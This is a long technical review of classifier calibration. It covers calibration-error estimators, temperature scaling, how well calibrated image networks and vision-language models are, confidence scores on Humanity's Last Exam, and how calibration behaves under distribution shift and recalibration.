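Kernel regression, an older method, estimates the accuracy at each confidence from predictions with similar confidence. Like most estimators that fit and score on the same labels, it usually overestimated the calibration error. The debiased estimator was too high about as often as it was too low, as it should be.

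Equal-count bins estimated the absolute error well for such a simple method. The main text describes them as statistically tied with V-ECE, though V-ECE does slightly better in the tables. For the squared error, their estimates were off by half as much as those from equal-width bins, which agrees with the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues.

The squared error matters most for the RMS measure, and the debiased estimator looks at least as good as V-ECE at estimating it. The tables show no significant difference between the two, although the main text ranks V-ECE first. But the median debiased estimate was 97% of the true squared error, while the median V-ECE estimate was 48%. For a true RMS error of 5 points, a typical V-ECE estimate would be about 3.5.

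On the multiclass problems, where the calibration error covers the predicted probabilities of all classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators. It overestimated the error on at most 2% of the test sets, compared with 98% for kernel regression.

An estimator that overshoots can still be good for comparing classifiers if it overshoots by a similar amount for all of them. When the researchers ranked the eight binary classifiers on each dataset by absolute error, equal-width bins had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true order, compared with 0.71 for equal-count bins and 0.66 for V-ECE.

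These classifiers work on tables of data, such as electricity prices and bank customers, rather than images. Many of the binary ones were already well calibrated, with a median absolute error of 0.012. Image classifiers tend to have confidences crowded near 1, which could change how the estimators rank. The benchmark also leaves out rankECE and the combination of the debiased estimator with equal-count bins, which best fits the proof by Kumar and colleagues.

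## How well calibrated image classifiers are, and how temperature scaling adjusts them

Published calibration errors for image classifiers range from less than half a percentage point to more than 16 points. The networks that researchers tested in 2017 were mostly overconfident, while some of the most accurate ones tested in 2025 were underconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's logits by one fitted number, usually removes much of the overconfidence or underconfidence if the images resemble those used to fit the number.

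### Overconfident networks in 2017

Guo and colleagues measured the ECE of classifiers on six image datasets. The worst result was 16.5%, for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Two networks tested on ImageNet had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%. The best was 0.4%, on photographs of house numbers, but that classifier labelled 98% of the images correctly. Confidence cannot go above 100%, so if a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE cannot be larger than its error rate, which is low on an easy dataset.

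To find out what made these networks overconfident, the researchers varied four features, mostly on CIFAR-100:

- Adding layers to a ResNet made its calibration worse.
- So did making a 14-layer ResNet wider, by giving each layer more filters (small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image).
- Batch normalization, which keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range during training, raised the ECE of a six-layer network, although it slightly improved accuracy.
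- Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's adjustable numbers small, improved the calibration of the 110-layer ResNet. Calibration went on improving well past the amount of weight decay that gave the best accuracy.

Designers at the time were changing all four features in the direction associated with overconfidence. The best ImageNet networks of 2015, for example, used about a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality, which is fair, because they don't show how each feature would produce overconfidence.

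They do offer the general explanation described earlier, that a network keeps raising its confidence after it has learned the training labels. Their evidence comes from training one ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its error rate on the test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its cross-entropy loss on the same images got worse.

A network can make fewer mistakes and still have a higher loss if it makes the remaining ones with more confidence, because confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Raising the probability of the correct class from 95% to 99% lowers the loss on an image by only 0.04. If the network picks the wrong class and the probability of the correct one drops from 5% to 1%, the loss on that image rises by 1.6.

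These results describe the convolutional networks of the mid-2010s, which process an image with layers of sliding filters. The measurements from 2021 and 2025 don't support treating the results as true of neural networks in general, though later papers often cite them that way.

### How temperature scaling works

Guo and colleagues also showed that a very simple repair works well. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

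$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the confidence unchanged. Higher temperatures lower it, towards 1/K for very large temperatures, where K is the number of classes. Temperatures below 1 raise it towards 100%.

Temperature scaling fits T after training, with the network's weights frozen. It chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images that the network has not trained on. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 such images for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet. The search takes a fraction of a second because T is the only number to find.

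Suppose a classifier gives its first, second and third choices the logits from the dog photograph, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5, on each of 1,000 held-out photographs. (Real logits vary from image to image, but using the same ones keeps the arithmetic short.) The first choice is right for 700 of the photographs, the second for 200 and the third for 100. The classifier has 80% confidence in its first choice but only 70% accuracy, so it is overconfident.

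With T = 1.35, the logits become 2.22, 0.89 and 0.37. Their exponentials are 9.23, 2.43 and 1.45, which add up to 13.11, and 9.23 divided by 13.11 is 0.704. Here are the results for four temperatures:

| T | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.7% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 1.253 |
| 1 | 80.2% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 0.831 |
| 1.35 | 70.4% | 18.6% | 11.0% | 0.803 |
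| 2 | 59.1% | 24.0% | 16.9% | 0.832 |

The loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.35, so that is the fitted value. The confidence is then 70.4% rather than exactly 70%, because a single temperature has to fit the frequencies of all three choices.

Temperature scaling does not change the predicted label, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and the exponential in the softmax preserves that order. It can therefore be added to a finished system without changing its accuracy.

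It also has an obvious limit, which shows when the formula for the confidence is rearranged:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_k)/T}}$$

Raising T increases every term in the sum (or leaves it unchanged, if two logits are tied), so confidence falls on every image, and lowering T has the opposite effect. No single temperature can therefore correct a classifier that is underconfident around 60% and overconfident around 95%.

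For the networks of 2017 this hardly mattered, since they were overconfident nearly everywhere. Guo and colleagues report these ECE values:

| Network | Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 196 car models | 4.3% | 2.4% |
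| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |

After temperature scaling, the ResNet on CIFAR-100 is better calibrated than LeNet, as well as more accurate. Most of the ResNet's miscalibration was general overconfidence, the easiest kind to correct.

### Better-calibrated designs in 2021

Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested whether more accurate networks were still worse calibrated. They measured the calibration of 180 networks from 16 families, using 40,000 ImageNet images for testing and another 10,000 for fitting temperatures. Two of the families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, do not use convolutions. Both split the image into patches. Vision Transformers then calculate how much each patch should influence the others, while MLP-Mixers combine the patches with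 simpler layers.

Both families were more accurate than the networks of 2017 and better calibrated, before and after temperature scaling. A large Vision Transformer with 88.2% accuracy had an ECE of 0.017, and a smaller one with 80.6% accuracy had an ECE of 0.010. BiT, a family of ResNets trained on very large image collections, was also well calibrated. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, was well calibrated for its accuracy.

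An ECE of 0.010 is so low that chance may explain most of it. The study used 100 equal-count bins of 400 images each. With confidences like those of the ResNet-152 discussed earlier, a perfectly calibrated classifier would score up to about 0.011 on such a test. The results are good evidence that these networks were well calibrated, but they are little help in judging which of two good ones was better.

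Some of the 2017 pattern held within each family, where the larger models usually had a slightly higher ECE but made fewer mistakes. However, this depends on the number of bins used to measure ECE. Among the BiT networks after temperature scaling, the more accurate ones had a higher ECE with few bins and a lower ECE with many, because noise raises ECE more for less accurate networks.

The amount of pre-training data does not seem to explain the differences between model families. A small BiT network had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling, whether it was pre-trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika had found large benefits from pre-training, but they compared it with no pre-training, on smaller datasets and without temperature scaling.) Minderer and colleagues suspect that the design of the network matters most, particularly the lack of convolutions.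 That was a reasonable guess in 2021, but later tests on medical images gave the opposite result.

The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, the only one trained with label smoothing, stood out as clearly underconfident. Ordinary training sets the target probability for the correct class at 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target to, say, 90% and spreads the rest over the other classes. A network that learns to reproduce such targets will report about 90% confidence even on images that it almost always labels correctly.

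Label smoothing was thought to improve calibration. To test this, the researchers trained EfficientNets with different amounts of it. Networks trained with some smoothing had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but those trained without smoothing were the best calibrated afterward. The researchers concluded that smoothing only lowers confidence by an arbitrary amount, which temperature scaling can do more precisely.

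### Underconfident networks in 2025

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks were underconfident: ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network, and the transformers EVA and BEiT. They compared these with a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer, using 45,000 ImageNet images for testing and 5,000 for recalibration.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
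|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

If ConvNeXt is underconfident at every level, its average confidence is about 77%, nine points below its accuracy. Like ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT had higher accuracy and higher ECE than the older networks. The appendix repeats the comparison with the RMS error and with 25 and 50 bins, and the pattern still holds.

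Hekler and colleagues may overstate this result when they present it as a new trade-off between accuracy and calibration, in contradiction to Minderer and colleagues. Hekler's group tested one version each of six networks, which shows that very accurate networks can be badly underconfident, but not that greater accuracy makes calibration worse. The Vision Transformers in the two studies also had quite different errors (0.038 against 0.010 to 0.017). The number of bins cannot explain this difference, because the 2021 study used more bins and should have had more noise. Networks with the same design can evidently differ in calibration because of how they were trained.

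The study does not establish why the newer networks are underconfident. The possible causes it lists are their design, their huge training collections, and modern training techniques such as altering the images and regularization (methods that discourage a network from memorizing its training data). The training techniques seem the most likely cause, given what Minderer and colleagues found about label smoothing, a form of regularization, but nobody has separated the effects of these factors in these networks.

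Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to about a sixth of its original value and the Vision Transformer's to about half. ConvNeXt had the higher ECE before scaling and the lower ECE afterward, a reversal that had also occurred with LeNet and the ResNet in 2017. The Swin Transformer hardly improved. A classifier that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others would respond this way, though Hekler and colleagues suggest only that something in the Swin Transformer's design interferes with the scaling.

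Underconfidence is often the less dangerous error in medicine, as they point out, though it can send doctors more cases than necessary.

#### Medical images

Most calibration research uses photographs from the web, so Hekler and colleagues repeated the test on four medical datasets. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer, and trained them further on each set:

- 780 ultrasound images of the breast, with benign or malignant lesions
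- 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, in seven types
- 109,309 scans of the retina, in four classes
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four medical image sets. On ImageNet before temperature scaling, though, ConvNeXt was much worse calibrated than the Vision Transformer. The researchers think convolutions suit medical images because they pick up local textures and edges, which is plausible but untested. Temperature scaling helped about as much on the skin images as on ordinary photographs, and less on the other three sets.

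The results for the breast images deserve some caution. Even if all 780 were used for testing, 15 bins would hold 52 images each, and the accuracy in a bin would have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. But the convolutional networks also did better on the retinal scans, of which there are far more. Someone who picks a network for a hospital because of its calibration on ImageNet may well pick the wrong one.

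### Models that state their confidence

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. It can label images, but it has no softmax over a fixed list of classes, so researchers need another way to measure its confidence. They can ask the model to write its confidence as a number, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer.

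The last of these can fail completely. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 questions about everyday photographs. The model's confidence was about 99.9% on nearly every answer, but 55.6% were right.

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on three sets of questions about medical images, mainly radiology scans. They asked each question 20 times to estimate each model's confidence. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate, was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%.

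Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. In 15 comparisons between two models of the same family, the larger model had the lower calibration error in eight and the higher in seven. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or warned of a penalty for mistakes did not reliably improve calibration either.

Recalibration worked much better. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the confidences. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions.

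With equal-count bins, however, the errors after Platt scaling were more than twice as high, at 0.109 and 0.100. This may be partly because equal-count bins can split answers tied at the same round number into small groups with noisy accuracies. If so, the lower figures are closer to the true errors.

Recalibrated confidence can still be nearly useless for spotting mistakes. Byun and colleagues calculated the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing. For InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on questions with fixed choices, the chance was 52% both before and after Platt scaling. Platt scaling turns a misleading "95%" into something near the model's average accuracy, but it cannot change how the answers rank by confidence. Adding a separate signal of whether the answer depended on the image raised the chance by about five percentage points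 on average.

#### Training for better stated confidence

Another approach is to train the model itself. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) had Qwen3-VL models state two confidences, one for what they see in the image and one for their reasoning. The method combines the two with the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. During training, the model gets a reward for a correct answer and a penalty equal to the squared difference between its combined confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. Another reward term keeps the confidence about the image close to an estimate of how strongly the description depends on the image.

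Averaged over 13 sets of visual questions, the ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for the model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.401 to 0.071 for the one with 8 billion. Some of the improvement came from better answers. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 52% to 73%, which alone would have reduced its overconfidence by 21 points if its confidence had stayed the same. The strongest rival training method is a fairer comparison, with 70% accuracy and an ECE of 0.167. Results also varied widely between question sets, and the smaller model still had an ECE of 0.335 on one set of university-level questions.

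Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that such a stated confidence is mostly not the model's assessment of its own answer. They tested the smaller model before and after this training by replacing its written description of the image with a quite different one. The stated confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases before the training and in 82 to 90% after it.

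They also hid parts of the reasoning from the model before it gave its confidence. Its confidence dropped a little as they hid more, but rose again when they hid everything. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in the reasoning did not systematically lower the confidence that followed.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking the particular answer. It would be like a forecaster who gives the yearly average of rainy days as the chance of rain every morning, except that the model would have a separate average for each kind of question. Such averages are fine for estimating how many answers in a batch are wrong, but they are much less help to a doctor who wants to know whether the model misread a particular scan.

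### The RMS error in Humanity's Last Exam

The studies in this section measure different kinds of confidence in different ways:

| Study | Source of the confidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Largest softmax output | ECE, 15 equal-width bins |
| Minderer and colleagues | Largest softmax output | ECE, 100 equal-count bins |
| Hekler and colleagues | Largest softmax output | ECE, 15 equal-count bins |
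| Erol | Probabilities of the words | ECE, 10 equal-width bins |
| Byun and colleagues | Repeated answers or a stated number | ECE, also with equal-count bins |
| Xiao and colleagues | Stated numbers | ECE |
| Scale Labs | Stated number | RMS error, equal-count bins |

Figures from different rows are not comparable. The last row is the least comparable because it reports RMS error, which can be several times higher than the ECE.

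Humanity's Last Exam is mainly a test of language models, since only 14% of its 2,500 questions require a diagram or figure. Another language model checks each answer against the official answer. Scale Labs then computes the RMS calibration error with adaptive bins, using the default settings of the code by Hendrycks and co-authors. *AssertBench* (2025), which tests whether language models maintain their assertions, uses the same procedure with 50 answers per bin.

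If the default is 100 answers per bin, as in PyTorch-OOD's copy of Hendrycks's code, the exam has 25 bins. Noise then adds at most 5² to the squared error, which raises a true error of 19.4 to a score of 20 and affects higher scores even less. That copy also omits the last bin. If the exam's version does too, it leaves out the 100 most confident answers (4% of the total) and slightly understates the error of an overconfident model.

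When the exam appeared in early 2025, Scale Labs and its partner, the Center for AI Safety, reported RMS errors above 70% for all the models they tested. The errors on the current leaderboard run from 20% to 89%. A useful yardstick is a model that states 100% confidence every time, whose RMS error would be roughly its share of wrong answers:

| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | RMS error at constant 100% confidence |
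|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| Second-highest accuracy | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |

The names and scores of the last six models come from Scale Labs' May 2026 results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is barely better calibrated than it would be if it always reported complete certainty. The model just above it has almost the same accuracy but less than half the calibration error, so calibration on these questions depends on more than accuracy. Higher accuracy does explain some of the improvement since 2025, because a model that answers half the questions correctly has less room to be overconfident than one that answers a twentieth of them correctly.

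The way the organizers chose the questions also makes models look worse. Human reviewers considered a question only after several language models had failed to answer it correctly, so the exam is full of questions that such models get wrong, sometimes confidently. A model could be well calibrated on questions in general and still be overconfident on this exam. Mistakes in the official answers also make models look worse, because some correct answers are marked wrong. Scale Labs expects such mistakes to limit the best scores eventually, and a corrected version of the exam now exists.

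Scale Labs called the early results strong evidence of "confabulation/hallucination", or making up false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence would get a perfect score of zero if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible score if they were all right.

The objection is correct given how RMS error is defined, so a low RMS error does not prove that a model rarely makes things up. The objection weakens what Scale Labs inferred from the early results less. When fewer than 10% of the answers are right and the RMS error is above 80%, the model must have stated high confidence in many wrong answers.

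## Calibration when the images change

A classifier that is calibrated on its test images can be badly overconfident on others. Researchers call a difference between the images in use and those in training and testing a distribution shift. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or fog settles on a road, and the classifier then usually makes more mistakes than it did in testing. To stay calibrated, its confidence would have to fall as much as its accuracy, but confidence usually falls less.

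### Why calibration need not carry over

The accuracy at any confidence level is an average over all the images that receive that confidence. Suppose that 80% of the images with 90% confidence are sharp and 20% are blurred, and that the classifier labels 95% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones correctly. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, so it is calibrated at this level. Then the lens gets dirty, and 80% of the images at this level are blurred. The accuracy drops to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75, and the classifier is overconfident by 15 points, although its accuracy on each kind of image has not changed.

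*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves when calibration survives such a change. The paper assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image does not. Under this assumption, the accuracy at a confidence level stays the same if and only if the old and new images at that level have the same average probability of a correct label. For example, the dirty lens would not have affected the classifier's calibration at this level if the classifier had been right on 90% of both the sharp and the blurred images.

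### Test sets with changed images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- Noise: the grain of low light, the random arrival of light particles, and bit errors.
- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera rushing towards the object.
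- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, local stretching, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged versions of each photograph. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. The researchers also made one extra corruption per group, so some later studies use 16 or 19 corruptions.

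*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs with no artificial damage, collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new images, and a ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate images, the original accuracies came back almost exactly, so they attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Accuracy fell this much even on a careful copy of the test set, so it would be optimistic to assume that a classifier will stay as accurate at a new hospital.

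The photographs in ImageNet-A are also real, but they were chosen because classifiers mislabel them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes. They discarded every image that a pair of ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly, along with any for which either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This filter cut 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925, and limiting repeated mistakes and selecting by hand left 80. The full set has 7,500 images. The researchers estimate that people label about 90% of them correctly, while a newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2% correctly.

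Calibration results on ImageNet-A need careful interpretation, because this way of choosing images creates overconfidence by itself. If someone kept only the images that a perfectly calibrated classifier gets wrong, its accuracy on them would be zero at every confidence level, and it would look very overconfident. The effect is weaker but still present for networks not used in the filtering, because they share many of the ResNet-50's mistakes.

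### The first large comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of calibration methods under distribution shift. They tested ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities, which gives 80 corrupted test sets per dataset. The table shows the median ECE across these test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

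| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on undamaged images, reduced calibration error on both datasets, but the error remained large under the worse corruptions. The method uses the same temperature for a clear photograph and a foggy one, so it cannot correct for a drop in accuracy that did not occur on the images used to fit it.

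Dropout here means switching off random parts of the network and averaging many predictions. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that start training from different random numbers. Ensembles stayed best calibrated under strong corruption, probably because their networks' predictions differ more on strange images. If one network gives "dog" 90% and another gives "cat" 90%, neither label can average more than 50%. To check whether size alone was the reason, the researchers doubled the number of filters in single networks, but this did not improve calibration under medium or strong corruption. Ten networks take ten times as much computing as one, although most of the benefit came from the first five.

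### AugMix on clean and corrupted images

AugMix alters a network's training images to prepare it for shifts. It makes three altered copies of a photograph, each with one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours. It then blends the copies in random proportions and blends the result with the original. The network processes the original and two such blends, and the training loss penalises differences between the three sets of class probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness, so the corruptions were new to the network.

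The table lists the RMS calibration error of four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. It also includes Mixup, an older method that blends pairs of training images.

| Network | Standard: clean | Standard: corrupted | AugMix: clean | AugMix: corrupted | Mixup: clean | Mixup: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 5.4% | 21.2% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 12.6% | 9.7% |
| DenseNet | 7.5% | 26.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 15.6% | 12.9% |
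| WideResNet | 6.8% | 27.6% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| ResNeXt | 3.0% | 16.4% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 13.5% | 11.7% |
| Mean | 5.7% | 23.0% | 3.6% | 8.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |

With standard training, the average calibration error quadrupled on corrupted images. AugMix greatly reduced it, to 8.5%, and no architecture did worse with AugMix than with standard training. The lowest error on clean images, 2.2%, may be mostly noise, since a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same accuracy could have a measured error of up to 2.5% with bins of 100 images.

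Much of the improvement in calibration on corrupted images seems to come from AugMix classifying more of them correctly. The error rate (the share of wrong labels) rose from 5.4% to 29.0% with standard training, but only from 5.1% to 12.5% with AugMix. For each extra point of error rate, the RMS error rose by 0.73 points with standard training and 0.66 with AugMix. This crude comparison suggests that confidence tracked the drop in accuracy only slightly better with AugMix.

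The results on ImageNet-C are more encouraging. For networks with AugMix and ensembles, the RMS calibration error stayed roughly steady as the corruption became more severe, even though the number of mistakes rose, so confidence must have fallen along with accuracy.

### Does underconfidence explain the Mixup results?

Mixup networks had the worst calibration on clean images, yet all four were better calibrated on corrupted ones. Mixup blends images and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of 70% "dog" and 30% "cat". As with label smoothing, a network trained on such targets may well learn to be less than fully confident even about an unblended photograph of a dog. If the network is underconfident on clean images, corruption can improve its calibration by lowering its accuracy towards its confidence.

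The RMS error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the error rates provide indirect evidence. The ResNeXt with Mixup mislabelled only 4.2% of clean images, which leaves little room for overconfidence. To reach an RMS error of 13.5% through overconfidence alone, the network would have to do something like assign 100% confidence to 10% of the images, mislabel 43% of those, and make no mistakes on the rest. That is possible but very strange. Underconfidence of 13 or 14 points on most images would easily produce the same score.

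The fall in the RMS calibration error under corruption supports the same conclusion. Mixup's average error rate rose from 5.2% to 23.5%, which should have made an overconfident network's calibration worse.

The Mixup networks trained with a fifth as much weight decay as the others. Guo and colleagues had linked weak weight decay to overconfidence, so this difference should have made underconfidence less likely. Underconfidence is therefore the most likely explanation for the calibration error on clean images, though confirming it would require the average confidences. The 11.4% error on corrupted images is harder to interpret because it could combine underconfidence on mild corruptions with overconfidence on severe ones.

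### Newer networks that seem to improve

Hekler and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer networks on ImageNet. As the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, the three older networks in this group (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) became more overconfident. The other three (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on clean images and had a lower ECE on corrupted ones. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older three and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the others.

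A falling calibration error sounds like growing reliability, but it can come from the same weakness that makes older networks overconfident. In this invented example, both networks lose 14 points of accuracy and only 7 points of confidence:

| Network and images | Accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, clean | 80% | 84% | −4 points |
| Older, corrupted | 66% | 77% | −11 points |
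| Newer, clean | 86% | 77% | +9 points |
| Newer, corrupted | 72% | 70% | +2 points |

The newer network's average gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 9 points to 2, while its error rate doubles from 14% to 28%. Its confidence follows its accuracy no better than the older network's does. The gap shrinks because the newer network started out underconfident, whereas the older one started out overconfident. A second shift of the same size would leave the newer network overconfident by 5 points.

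This doesn't account for the whole difference between the real networks. Hekler and colleagues report that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsened more slowly with increasing corruption in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than in other families. This remained true after temperature scaling on clean images, which removes most of a network's initial underconfidence. That underconfidence is therefore less likely to explain the result, which is evidence of real robustness. Larger networks also kept their calibration better under shift than smaller ones, although they were slightly worse calibrated on clean images.

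Hekler and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to photographs of skin lesions, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners or characters on the image. On these photographs, the ECE rose along with the error rate for all four networks tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers conclude that the newer networks behave as they do on ImageNet because of their training, particularly on huge collections of similar photographs, rather than their design.

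### When recalibration does harm

In the invented example, temperature scaling on clean images would raise the newer network's average confidence from 77% to about 86%, to match its accuracy. Suppose it also raises confidence on the corrupted images by nine points, to 79%. Recalibration has removed the underconfidence that would have offset the shift, so the network, which is 72% accurate on these images, is now overconfident by 7 points instead of underconfident by 2.

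Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The three more elaborate recalibration methods they tried also worsened its calibration at these severities. Recalibration also made EVA less well calibrated on ImageNet-V2, which is a fairly mild shift. For ConvNeXt, recalibration improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

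The older ResNet and Vision Transformer still benefited from recalibration on both sets, because they started out overconfident and the shift made them more so. Recalibration harmed the newer networks, but they still had a lower ECE than the older ones. These results don't justify skipping recalibration altogether, since it works well on clean images and mild corruptions, but anyone who recalibrates an underconfident network should check it on shifted images before using it.

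### Recalibrating for the new images

The simplest remedy is to label some of the new images and recalibrate on those. Without labels, any method has to assume something about how the new images relate to the old ones.

Importance weighting, the most common approach, weights each old labelled image by how much more common such images are in the new setting. In the example with the dirty lens, blurred images went from 20% to 80%, so each gets a weight of 4, and each sharp image gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted accuracy is then 75%, which is the correct figure for the new setting. But if the old set contains only two blurred images, the result depends almost entirely on whether the classifier labelled those two correctly, and if it contains none, weighting cannot correct the estimate.

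Dong and colleagues avoid these weights. Their method, the expectation consistency loss, uses the condition they proved as a goal for training:

1. Add a second output layer to the network and train it on the old labelled images to estimate the probability of each label.
2. Group the old images and the new, unlabelled ones by the classifier's confidence.
3. In each group, compare the average estimated probabilities for the old and new images.
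4. Train the network to make these averages match, while it continues to learn the labels of the old images.

They tested this by training networks on two sets of handwritten digits and applying them to photographs of house numbers, a very large shift. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of distributionally robust learning, the best earlier method. The last column shows the ECE when the calibration method could use the labels of the new images.

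| Network | No adjustment | Temperature scaling | Best earlier method | Expectation consistency loss | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 61.3% | 23.7% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-20 | 68.2% | 68.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% | 0.5% |
| DenseNet-40 | 80.8% | 77.2% | 42.0% | 38.4% | 0.9% |

The new method beat the earlier one by only two to four points, and its errors were still far too large for any decision that depends on confidence. Using labels brought the error down to about 1%. Anyone who can get even a modest number of the new images labelled should probably try that first, since temperature scaling has only one number to fit.

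The method also requires retraining the network, so it can't simply be added to a finished system. Its second output layer never trains on labels from the new setting, and its probabilities may be wrong there for the same reasons as the classifier's confidences.

It also assumes, like importance weighting, that each image keeps the same label probabilities. That is reasonable for digits, because the setting rarely changes which digit an image shows, but less so in medicine. A faint shadow on a scan might turn out to be cancer in 5% of people at a routine screening and 30% of patients at a specialist clinic. The images could look exactly alike, so comparing unlabelled images would not show that the confidences need to change.

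### Images of no known class

A classifier may also receive images that belong to none of its classes, such as a photograph of a bridge when its classes are all animals. Any label it assigns to these images is wrong, so its accuracy on them is zero, and a calibrated confidence would also be zero. A CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence cannot go below 10%, so its RMS error on a test set of only such images is at least 10 points.

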